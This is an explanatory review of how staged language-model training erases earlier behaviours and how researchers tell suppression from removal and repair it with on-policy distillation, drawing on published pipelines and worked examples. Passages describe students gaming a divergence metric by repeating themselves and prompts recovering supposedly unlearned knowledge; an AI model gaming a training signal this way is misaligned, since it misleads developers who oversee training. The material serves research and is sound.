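# Keeping a model's earlier behaviours through staged training

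## Staged training, and what it means to keep or lose a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. What it does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train such a model in stages, each with its own data and objective, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. As a side effect, a stage that makes the model better at mathematics can make it worse at something it previously did well. Developers mostly release the final weights, so the model that users get includes any such loss.

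Researchers have tried several ways of keeping the earlier behaviour available, but they first had to ask whether it had really gone. The work is spread across post-training, continual learning, interpretability and unlearning (the deliberate deletion of knowledge from a trained model), and each field has its own terms for the problem.

### The stages and their order

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing budget. The model gets most of its knowledge at this stage, by learning to predict the next token in a huge mixture of web text, code and scientific writing. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives unusually full figures for a family of six open models. The largest has 375 billion weights and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

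Mid-training keeps the objective but changes the data. During this stage, the developers of the same model trained it on about 1.9 trillion further tokens of more carefully chosen material, with more long documents, reasoning and code. They also increased the amount of text it can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. People use the term "mid-training" loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes specialised data with general data.

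Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts next tokens, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), describing one common recipe, says this teaches the model to follow instructions and format its answers well. Many pipelines add direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a fixed rule can score the answers, for example by checking a numerical result or running a software test, the method is usually called RL with verifiable rewards.

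*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that went through all of these stages in the standard order. That order is only a convention, though. The K2 Team trained five separate RL specialists from its flagship's last mid-training checkpoint, merged them into one model, and did SFT last. Pipelines can also fork. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two SFT variants of one model, which each have their own RL run and never share weights afterwards.

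A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment in training. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints, covering every stage of all six models. These let outsiders see when a behaviour appeared and when it disappeared, but they don't fully settle which stage was responsible, because each stage builds on the earlier ones. To address this, the experiments in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models trained in five ways (SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then RL, SFT then DPO then RL, and SFT then RL then DPO).

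### How far each stage moves the weights

The size of the weight change in a training stage might indicate how much the stage damages earlier behaviours. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured this change in publicly released models, as a fraction of the norm (overall size) of the starting weights. Long stretches of pretraining changed the weights by about 37%, and SFT by about 15%. RL applied directly to a pretrained model changed them by roughly 0.1%, and DPO by a similar amount or less.

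The share of weights that changed at all follows a similar pattern. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that mid-training changed more than 90% of weights and RL about 5%. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that RL changed between 4% and 31.5% of weights in the models it covers, while SFT changed between 85% and 94%.

Some of the weights that look untouched in these counts may have changed by too little to show in the saved file. Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small changes. Shiromani re-ran one released DPO stage with 32-bit weights, then rounded the result to bf16, and found about 48% of the weights identical to their starting values, the same share as in the released model.

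RL may be unable to erase much, but the small size of its weight changes doesn't establish that. Shiromani also compared each update with random changes of the same size and found that the RL updates shifted the model's next-token probabilities some 400 to 1,500 times as much, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. A tiny change to the weights can alter behaviour a great deal if it is in the right direction, and we can't tell from its size what happened to any particular skill.

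### Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards

Suppose a model goes through three stages: pretraining, SFT on instructions, and RL on mathematics problems. After SFT, it follows requests such as "answer in a two-column table" nine times in ten, but after RL, only four times in ten. Knowing what RL does to the weights helps explain how this could happen.

The method in many current pipelines is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and a checker gives each one a reward r. An answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

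A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives the correct answer an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the first answer's tokens more likely after that prompt and the other three answers' tokens less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain by changing any one token's probability. GRPO uses the group average in place of the second network that older methods trained to estimate the expected reward.

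Under this formula, if all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) therefore keeps only prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and uses 256 of them per update with 16 answers each. The advantage only measures how an answer compares with the others to the same prompt. As *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out, when all the answers are poor, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage.

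The most important detail for the table-making model is that the advantage applies to the whole answer. If the checker looks only at the final number, and the correct answers happen to be written in rambling plain prose, GRPO makes rambling prose more likely along with correct arithmetic. The standard form of the method limits this with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. But *Harder Is Better* (2026) cites later versions that drop the penalty, and the recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* has none either. Without the penalty, the objective protects a stage-two habit only if the reward happens to measure it. The *Priming* recipe does measure a little formatting, setting the reward to zero when the tags around the model's reasoning are malformed.

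### What "forgetting" can mean

The fall from nine in ten to four in ten is forgetting, meaning a measured loss of an earlier behaviour after later training. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting similarly, as the rise in a model's prediction error on its original pretraining text. A figure like this describes what the model outputs in response to ordinary prompts. It doesn't show what other methods could get the model to output, or what its internal representations still encode.

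A model's answers can fail to reflect what it represents internally, and a later training stage can cause or correct this. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from these hidden states. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used probes on six base models and their post-trained versions to predict whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers less accurate on average, and in the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change came during SFT. Post-training helped in a companion test on whether negated statements are true. Probes recovered the truth almost perfectly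 from every model, but several base models failed to use it in their answers, which the later stages corrected.

A model can lose a behaviour through suppression, where it no longer shows the behaviour but its weights still hold what the behaviour needs, or through removal, where the weights no longer hold this and the model would have to learn it again. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction that can be tested by experiment. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, they call forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings the score almost back to its original level. In practice, many cases probably fall in between, with part of a skill suppressed and part of it removed.

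Several explanations fit the model's loss of tables equally well. RL may have made prose the default while leaving the ability to build a table intact. The hidden states may still encode the request for a table, but that information may no longer affect the output. Or the updates may have overwritten whatever the model relied on to build a table. The loss could also be temporary. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argued that scores often drop because the fit between model and task is disturbed, while the knowledge remains. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), models' recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. A score taken at one moment can't distinguish these phases. Another possibility is that the answers have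 grown so long that they hit the output limit before reaching the table.

### Tests that separate suppression from removal

The easiest test is to change the prompt. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, showed that rewording a question, or putting a few worked examples before it, could bring back much of what unlearning methods had apparently deleted. If the model makes tables again when the request moves from the start of the prompt to the end, it never lost the ability. Recovery with worked examples is weaker evidence, since the examples display the format being tested. Recovery with prompts optimised by computer search is weaker still, because Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, estimated that one such prompt could hold roughly as much information as the answers it drew out.

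Failing to find a prompt that elicits a behaviour is weak evidence that the model has lost it. Xu and colleagues studied models whose overall performance had collapsed after repeated unlearning. Adversarial prompts and worked examples did not restore their performance, but brief retraining did.

Probes read a model's hidden states rather than its output, and their results are easy to over-interpret. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models a list of pairs, some distracting text, and then a question about one pair. Over 2,400 steps of GRPO on coding tasks, one model's accuracy with ten pairs fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe of its hidden states showed no clear trend. This suggests suppression, but Ravulapalli and Chadha don't claim it, because failing to detect a trend in a single run does not show that nothing changed.

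They also found that a probe fitted once, before the RL, dropped from 86% to 71% over training, while one refitted at every checkpoint dropped only to 79%. An old probe therefore exaggerates the loss, though in this comparison even the refitted one showed some. A more basic problem is that a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. This matters for the table-making model because its prompt contains the word "table". A probe would very likely find that word in the hidden states whether or not the model could still produce a table.

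Relearning tests measure how little training it takes to bring the behaviour back. Xu and colleagues used one unlearning method to lower a model's accuracy on a set of targeted texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single pass of fine-tuning on those same texts restored it to about 77%, but the model could have learned them afresh. Fine-tuning on other data also restored performance, but more slowly.

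Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a cleaner design that retrains the model on some of the supposedly deleted facts and tests it on others that nobody could guess from them. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) similarly retrains on paragraphs about a topic that leave out the answers to the test questions, and counts any recovery as a sign of suppression.

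Even a test that retrains a model on some examples and measures recovery on the rest can mislead. Feng and colleagues took a model released before a set of questions about invented authors existed, trained it on some of the questions, and saw its score rise on the rest, which concerned different invented people. The model had nothing to recover, so it must have picked up regularities in the questions. They also found that relearning takes more examples when its data differ in format from the data used for unlearning, so a slow recovery doesn't prove that the behaviour was removed either. I think the sensible control is a model that never had the behaviour and gets the same retraining. This control is essential for formatting, because a format is a general rule that a few hundred examples might well teach to a model that had never followed it. The relevant measure is how much faster the stage-three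 model learns the behaviour than the control does.

### Filtering, and the alternatives to it

Developers often keep a behaviour out of a model by filtering, or excluding the material that carries it. They can filter the training data. Runwal and colleagues kept only web documents above a set quality score, and *OLMo-Detect* describes preference data filtered for one particular habit, leaving out responses that mention a date cutoff. When a model writes the material for the next round of training, developers can also filter its sampled answers. Runwal and colleagues did this with generated programming solutions, keeping only those that another model had judged correct.

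Choosing a checkpoint is also a filter, because a developer who keeps one set of weights and discards the others loses everything that only the others could do. The imaginary developer released the stage-three weights because their mathematics scores were better, and so lost the tables that the stage-two model could produce, although nobody had decided against them.

Developers need extra methods to keep the earlier behaviour. They can give it its own parameters, either in an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model) or in routed experts, where a learned router picks among several sets of weights for each token. They can also merge models that share a starting point by adding or averaging their weights; the K2 Team combined its five RL specialists this way in a few minutes and kept most of what each had gained. Or they can use the saved checkpoint as a teacher and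 train the current model to imitate it. In the on-policy form of this distillation, the stage-three model would write its own answers to formatting requests and the stage-two model would score every token.

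## Restoring a damaged behaviour with the earlier model as teacher

A developer who kept the stage-two checkpoint can use it to train the table-making habit back into the stage-three model. Many recent attempts at such repairs use on-policy distillation, and two well-documented ones recovered most of the lost score in a short run. A fast recovery is some evidence that the behaviour was in the weights all along, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

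### How on-policy distillation works

In traditional distillation, developers fine-tune the other model, the student, on answers that the teacher writes. The student trains only on text that the teacher would write, so when it makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that its training didn't include. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead.

Each step begins with the student writing an answer to a prompt, one sampled token at a time. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, then processes the prompt and the answer in a single pass. This gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to each token the student chose. The advantage of a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

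A_t = log p_T(y_t) − log p_S(y_t)

Here y_t is the token at position t, and p_T and p_S are its probabilities under the teacher and the student, given the prompt and the tokens the student has generated so far. The weight update works much as it does in GRPO, except that each token has its own advantage instead of one shared across the whole answer.

Suppose a user asks the stage-three model, the student, for a two-column table. The student gives the token that opens a table a probability of 0.05, while the stage-two model, the teacher, gives it 0.40. If the student samples that token, its advantage is ln(0.40/0.05), or about +2.08, and training makes it more likely. More often the student begins with "The", to which it gives a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives 0.10. The advantage is then ln(0.10/0.60), or about −1.79, and training makes "The" less likely. Where the two models agree,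 the advantage is close to zero. The method uses no checker.

Token-level scores can also locate a mistake. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning. The final answer was wrong but received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

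Averaged over the student's samples, the advantage is the negative of the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The forward version swaps the roles of the models:

reverse KL = sum over tokens of p_S × log(p_S / p_T)

forward KL = sum over tokens of p_T × log(p_T / p_S)

Reverse and forward KL are both zero when the distributions match, but they weight mismatches differently. In the table example, if we group all other tokens together, the reverse KL is about 0.85 and the forward KL about 0.83. The reverse KL comes almost entirely from "The", which the student overuses, while the forward KL comes almost entirely from the table token, which the student underuses.

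This matters most when the student has nearly stopped producing something. If the table token's probability had fallen to 0.0001, the student would write it about once in 10,000 attempts, and training would almost never get the chance to reward it. Computing the reverse KL over the whole vocabulary barely helps, because the gradient for each token includes the student's own probability as a factor. The upward push on the table token's raw score would be roughly 0.001, against 0.40 under forward KL. Fine-tuning on text written by the teacher approximates forward KL, since the teacher generates the tokens. Thinking Machines similarly says that supervised fine-tuning can add new tokens to a model's range, and that reverse KL then selects among those already in it. Reverse KL is therefore a good choice for a model that still makes tables four times in ten, but a poor one for a model that never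 makes them.

### Company documents and instruction following

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and also followed instructions. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open, already post-trained model with 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on the documents. They measured knowledge with questions about the documents, and instruction following with IF-eval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction.

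| Model | Questions on company documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before the new training | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The team included the chat data to try to prevent the loss. They generated it by having the original Qwen3-8B answer a broad public set of chat prompts from the Tulu 3 project. Training on at least 30% chat data preserved most of the instruction following, but no proportion preserved all of it, not even 100%. Updating only a small adapter didn't prevent the loss either.

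Surprisingly, training a model on its own answers can make it worse. The team checked this with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by fine-tuning it on answers it had just written. Its IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. They suggest that any finite batch of samples differs slightly from the distribution it came from, so the first updates change the weights a little. After that, the fixed dataset no longer matches what the model would write, and the errors accumulate. They didn't test this explanation directly. On-policy distillation avoids the problem they describe because the student writes new answers at every step and the teacher never changes.

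The repair used the original Qwen3-8B as teacher and the 70/30 model as student, on Tulu 3 prompts unrelated to the documents. IF-eval rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original 85%, but this model had lost only six points before the repair. The post gives no result for repairing the documents-only model, which had lost forty points.

The rise in document knowledge from 36% to 41% is more informative about suppression. The teacher scored only 18% on those questions and the prompts didn't cover them, so neither could have supplied the extra correct answers. If the rise is more than noise (the post gives no error bars), the student already had that knowledge and had been failing to use it.

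### Short answers lost to a judge

The other trial involved heavier damage. The Indian company Gnani.AI builds a model for English and eight Indian languages, with about 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) described the whole project in October. In November, *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely what the model had lost through RL.

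The team ran RL twice from the same SFT checkpoint. The run that produced the released model rewarded mathematics, structured output, workplace tool use and multiple-choice questions, but did not require answers in the user's language. On XQuAD-Indic, a benchmark where the model must copy a short answer out of a passage in an Indian language, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Among the answers that stayed in the right script, accuracy roughly doubled. This suggests that the model could still read the passages, although the questions it answered in the right script may have been easier.

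The other run added instruction following in Indian languages and a reward for using the right script. It raised the XQuAD-Indic score, but the new model almost never made two tool calls in one message when a task required them. The SFT checkpoint had done so in roughly 70% to 80% of cases. When given another turn, the new model supplied the missing call in 95 of the 96 cases the team examined. It could still make both calls, but rarely in one message, and a simple change of conditions could detect this suppression.

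Raj and colleagues then trained this second model with another round of RL. For the reward, they used ratings from a 26-billion-weight judge they had trained to compare two responses and rate how helpful each was. Scores on a coding benchmark rose by 13.2 points and on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, by 8.8. But within 20 steps the model's F1 score on XQuAD-Indic fell from 50.44 to 17.67.

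F1 measures word overlap between an answer and the reference. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). If the model puts a two-word reference in a twelve-word sentence, recall is perfect but precision is one in six, and F1 is about 0.29. This is largely what happened here. In their October report, Raj and colleagues found that the correct words still appeared in the answers about as often as before, but the model had begun to put them in a full sentence. They suspect that the judge scores fuller answers higher, but haven't measured this. In translation, the model failed differently, often copying the Indian-language source instead of translating it into English.

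The team used the model from before the judge training as teacher. At each position, the student learned from the teacher's 64 most likely next tokens, with forward and reverse KL weighted equally. They included the forward term because the student had stopped producing some kinds of answer that the teacher still gave. After 20 steps, the F1 score was back to 47.13, but the typical answer was 26 characters long, compared with the teacher's 18. Raj and colleagues stress in the November paper that the old behaviour had only partly returned.

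Across all six benchmarks that the judge training had damaged, the October report gives a recovery of 81%. Four of them involve extracting short answers. On these, the team also tried simply averaging the weights of the damaged model and its parent:

| Benchmark | F1 points lost | Recovered by distillation | Recovered by averaging weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-English | 38.25 | 74.5% | 65.8% |
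| XQuAD-Indic | 32.77 | 89.9% | 32.1% |
| IndicQA | 24.45 | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| XorQA-Indic | 24.46 | 99.1% | 46.1% |

Averaging needs no further training and kept more of the gains from the judge, but repaired only about half as much.

The 29,988 distillation prompts were all mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, in English and the eight Indian languages. None involved extracting an answer or translating, so the student can't have recovered by practising the tasks it had become worse at. A teacher that tends to give brief answers will do so on mathematics problems too, and the student apparently carried that tendency over to reading comprehension.

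For the same reason, it was hard to limit the repair to the damaged behaviour. Distillation also lowered the score on English IF-eval by 2.6 points and on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages by 4.8, and on some tasks the model more often failed to finish or returned nothing. The student kept all of the gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of the gains in code and mathematics, but only a third of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

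The October and November papers describe the same models, so they count as one trial. Both give the same starting points, teacher and distillation settings, and their figures are consistent. The October report lists a loss of 32.77 points on XQuAD-Indic, from 50.44 to 17.67, and recovering 89.9% of that loss gives a score of 47.13. According to the November paper, the team scored the repaired model on XQuAD-Indic alone, but the October report includes its results on many other benchmarks. Neither paper explains the difference. The 47.13 therefore has better support than the 81%, though it too comes from a single run.

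### What a quick recovery proves

The Indic student recovered after 20 steps of 128 answers each, or about 2,560 answers in total. This speed is only weak evidence that the behaviour had been suppressed rather than lost, because a student can also match its teacher quickly when it has no earlier training to recover. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of the model before any post-training, with RL on mathematics problems. They then used the result as teacher for a copy of the base model that had never been through RL. The copy reached the teacher's mathematics score in under 10 steps, where RL had needed 70. In a further run, the student roughly matched the teacher after training on a single mathematics problem, which it answered 5,120 times.

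One possible reply is that the base model already had the necessary skills and RL only made it use them more often. Thinking Machines offers a similar interpretation, in which RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy that distillation can then copy. If so, distillation works quickly for anything a model is close to being able to do, whether or not an earlier stage taught it. The stage-three model might relearn tables in ten steps only because any competent language model could learn to make them that quickly.

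How much a student can learn this way, if it was never taught the behaviour, depends on whether the teacher is passing on a skill or knowledge. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested this with an artificial task. The knowledge was a set of random tables, each assigning a digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only know an entry by having memorised it. The skill was combining several lookups. The starting student had memorised 20 tables and could solve chained problems, where each step uses the previous result, but it almost always failed on branching problems, where it had to work out separate parts and then join them.

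Tang and Yang trained one teacher further on branching problems and another on five new tables, then distilled each into a copy of the starting student using reverse KL. As a control, they also used the unchanged starting student as a teacher. Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.10% of problems with branching structures they had not seen before, compared with 0.72% for students of the control teacher. Students of the table teacher answered only 13.12% of single lookups in the new tables, compared with 0.03% for the control. Switching to forward KL restored much of the transfer of facts.

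So a skill's quick return under reverse KL is weak evidence that the student had kept it, since a student that never had the skill can learn it almost as well. The quick return of arbitrary facts would be much better evidence. The figure for facts varies, reaching 33% in one of the four models, and real skills are rarely as easy to separate from facts as the ones tested. Even so, following instructions and giving brief answers look more like skills than facts. The Indic repair is even harder to interpret, because half of its objective was forward KL, which can also pass on facts.

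The better evidence for suppression in the Indic model came before the repair, when the team found the correct words still in the longer answers. The recovery of translation also suggests suppression. Translating depends on a great many word pairings, which resemble Tang and Yang's tables more than a general skill, and a model seems unlikely to learn them in 20 steps from mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

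A model can recover even after some of its weights are deleted. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned a model, removing part of its network, and used the undamaged model as the teacher. Scores recovered, although in some cases the student's hidden states became less similar to the teacher's, which suggests that the student had found another way to do the task. The preprint is weak evidence because it still has a "TODO" in one heading and is inconsistent about whether similarity tracked recovery after forgetting.

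Like a relearning test, distillation therefore needs a control student that never had the behaviour, trained with the same teacher, prompts and number of steps. For the company assistant, this could be Qwen3-8B-Base after the same training on documents, since it skipped the stages that taught Qwen3-8B to follow instructions. Ideally, the two students would start with similar scores. Tang and Yang's unchanged teacher is a useful second control because it reveals any improvement from the additional training itself.

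Finding a student that never had the behaviour is difficult, though. The Gnani.AI team's SFT checkpoint could already extract short answers to some extent, and even a base model's pretraining data contains many instructions followed by suitable responses. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a convention that appears nowhere in the pretraining data. They would teach it to one of two otherwise identical models, put both through the same later stage, and then distil the convention into both.

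### When an earlier checkpoint helps and when it harms

Using an earlier checkpoint as the teacher can also undo progress. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-weight model that RL had improved at mathematics and trained it with its own pre-RL checkpoint as the teacher. Its performance fell back almost exactly to the pre-RL level. A 7-billion-weight teacher from the same family had nearly the same effect, even though it scored slightly higher than the student.

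Li and colleagues conclude that a good teacher needs to offer something beyond what the student has already seen in training. Taken literally, this would rule out both successful repairs, because an earlier checkpoint has seen nothing that its descendant hasn't. The findings are compatible if the teacher needs to offer something the student can't currently do. After the judge training, the Indic student could no longer answer briefly, so its earlier checkpoint had something to teach it. Li and colleagues' student had lost nothing that its old checkpoint could restore, and learning from that checkpoint only made it worse at mathematics.

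Distillation reduces every difference between the student and the earlier model that shows up on the training prompts, whether that difference is a lost behaviour or a later improvement. The choice of prompts therefore probably affects which improvements survive. Li and colleagues used mathematics problems, where the RL gains lay, and lost all of those gains. Thinking Machines used general chat and lost none of the knowledge from the documents. But the choice of prompts can't be the full explanation, because the Indic student kept its whole gain on one multiple-choice benchmark and only a third on another. The length of training may also matter. The Indic run continued for 100 steps, but the team evaluated only step 20.

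*Agentic-OPD* (2026) describes a more selective approach for models that use tools to carry out tasks. It distils only on problems where the old checkpoint does better than the student, and only from the student's failed attempts. This improved overall performance in all five domains, but some tasks still got worse.

Li and colleagues' other condition is that teacher and student should have similar "thinking patterns". They measure this by comparing the tokens to which each model assigns the highest probability at a given point. In successful runs, the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, while in failed runs it stayed flat. A model and its own earlier checkpoint should usually start with a high overlap, which makes repair easier than learning from an unrelated model. Where the overlap was low, fine-tuning the student on 200,000 answers from the teacher before the on-policy phase improved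 the final result. This might also help restore a behaviour that the student no longer produces at all.

Researchers disagree about why a strong teacher sometimes fails. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes this to teacher token scores that don't separate the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Li and colleagues ran a similar check using each answer's average score and found that a failed teacher separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as a successful one. They suspect, but haven't verified, that the failed teacher's scores pull the weights in conflicting directions, so the updates partly cancel out. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) also documents runs that stall while the student is still far from matching its teacher.

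Some failures come from small technical mismatches. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), the student and teacher used different special tokens to mark the end of an answer, so the student received a large penalty whenever it ended one. An equally persistent penalty on an ordinary token did no harm, because the student switched to other tokens to which the teacher also gave a high probability. A developer repairing a model with its own earlier checkpoint can mostly avoid this problem if no stage in between changed the conversation format.

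Damaged behaviour is harder to restore in long answers, because the further the student writes, the more its text can differ from anything the teacher would have written, and the less reliable the teacher's scores become. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists this loss of reliability among the method's main failure mechanisms. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reproduces it in a simple navigation task, where feedback late in the route became unreliable once the two models' targets were far enough apart. Li and colleagues measured the effect in language models by letting the teacher take over partway through the student's answers. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was correct more often than the student's by 37 percentage points, but after 16,000 tokens the difference was 2 points.

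A low divergence doesn't guarantee a good answer. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the behaviour is likely under the teacher. But *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that start repeating themselves. Once the repetition is in the text, the teacher also predicts more of it, so the two models' predictions match almost perfectly even though the answer is useless. A developer who monitors only the divergence during a repair would miss this, and needs to test the recovered behaviour directly.

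## Stage checkpoints and specialists as teachers in large training pipelines

Thinking Machines and the Gnani.AI team each repaired a model after noticing the damage, using a single earlier checkpoint as the teacher. In 2026, several developers of large models made this kind of repair a regular stage of training and used several teachers at once. This multi-teacher distillation works like the on-policy distillation in the earlier repairs, except that each prompt goes to the teacher that is best in the prompt's domain.

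The teachers can be checkpoints from earlier stages of the same pipeline, or specialists that developers train separately from one starting point and then combine. There is fairly good evidence that distillation works in these pipelines, but the evidence is mixed on whether it works much better than ways of combining models that need less compute.

### A closing distillation stage in GLM-5

Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights, in February 2026. According to *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), post-training began with SFT, followed by three stages of RL. The first stage, reasoning RL, covered mathematics, science, code and problems that the model solves with software tools. The team omitted the penalty for drifting from a reference model in this stage to speed up learning. Agentic RL then trained the model on longer tasks in software engineering,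 command-line work and web search. General RL came last and rewarded accuracy, a natural tone, and quality in tasks such as writing and translation.

In the final stage, the team distilled from the last checkpoints of earlier stages. They wanted to recover skills from SFT, reasoning RL and general RL, but don't mention agentic RL. They drew the prompts from the teachers' RL training sets and mixed them in "appropriate proportions", without giving numbers. It isn't clear which prompts the SFT checkpoint received, since it had no RL training set. Distillation doesn't depend on comparing several answers to the same prompt, so the team sampled one answer per prompt, compared with 32 in reasoning RL.

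The student presumably started as the general RL checkpoint, because that stage came last. If so, teacher and student were identical at first on general prompts, and every advantage was zero. This teacher had nothing to restore, but it could keep the student from losing general skills while the other teachers changed it. Li and colleagues found that a model trained with its own pre-RL checkpoint as teacher lost everything RL had added. Sending each prompt to the teacher for its domain limits this danger, because an old checkpoint that scores only those answers has less opportunity to undo later progress elsewhere.

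The GLM-5 team writes that the distillation "effectively mitigates capability regression", but their description of the stage includes no scores from before and after it. The finished model's benchmark results can't confirm the claim either, because they reflect the combined effect of every stage.

### A distillation stage in the middle of Nemotron-Cascade 2

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, from March 2026, has 30 billion weights, with 3 billion active for each token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* about which stages caused damage. Their pipeline includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trained on human preferences scores the answers.

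| Stage | What it trained | Reported effects on other behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reasoning, chat, coding and tool use | Starting point for the later stages |
| Instruction-following RL, about 180 steps | Instructions a program can check, such as word limits | Could lower human-preference scores; long runs made answers needlessly long |
| Multi-domain RL, about 70 steps | Multiple-choice science questions, tool calls, structured output | No losses observed |
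| Multi-teacher distillation, about 40 to 50 steps | Recovery of earlier losses | See below |
| RLHF, about 30 steps | Answers that people prefer | No losses reported for the final recipe |
| Long-context RL, about 30 steps | Questions about long documents | Unrelated scores fell when the team mixed in other domains, so they used only long-context data |
| Code RL | Competitive programming | None reported |
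| Software-engineering RL | Fixing faults in existing programs | None reported |

Yang and colleagues write that RL with checkable answers often made the model's outputs less varied and its reasoning shorter, which could hurt its mathematics, but they don't say which stage did this. They are also inconsistent about RLHF, writing in one passage that it barely affected instruction following and in another that it could partly come at the expense of instruction following. The loss in instruction following was severe when they ran RLHF both with and without the model's reasoning mode, so they kept only the version with reasoning.

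The team chose the order of the stages to limit such losses. They put instruction following first because it damaged human-preference scores, which a later stage could restore. They then used three teachers for the distillation:

- For mathematics, the teacher was the first SFT checkpoint, from before any RL.
- For human preferences, it was a side branch that the team had trained with RLHF directly from the SFT checkpoint.
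- For the domains of the first two RL stages, it was a checkpoint from after those stages.

The mathematics teacher is a clear example of how a model in a large pipeline can be better at a task at an intermediate stage than it is later. The team had saved the SFT checkpoint, which was better at mathematics than the checkpoints later trained from it.

Yang and colleagues compared distillation with further RL from the same starting checkpoint. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, GRPO on mathematics alone raised the score from 89.9 to 91.0 after 25 steps. Distillation reached 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher's score. The one-point difference is less than a third of one problem, and the runs differ slightly in length, so this result mainly shows that distillation was no worse.

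The results on ArenaHard v2, where a judge model rates answers to demanding requests, are stronger:

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The saving is larger when measured in answers than in steps. Distillation used 512 answers per step, or about 27,000 in total. The RLHF comparison needed about 328,000 if it used the batch size listed for the RLHF stage. However, these figures leave out the teacher's own earlier RLHF training. The mathematics teacher needed no extra training, because the pipeline had already produced the SFT checkpoint.

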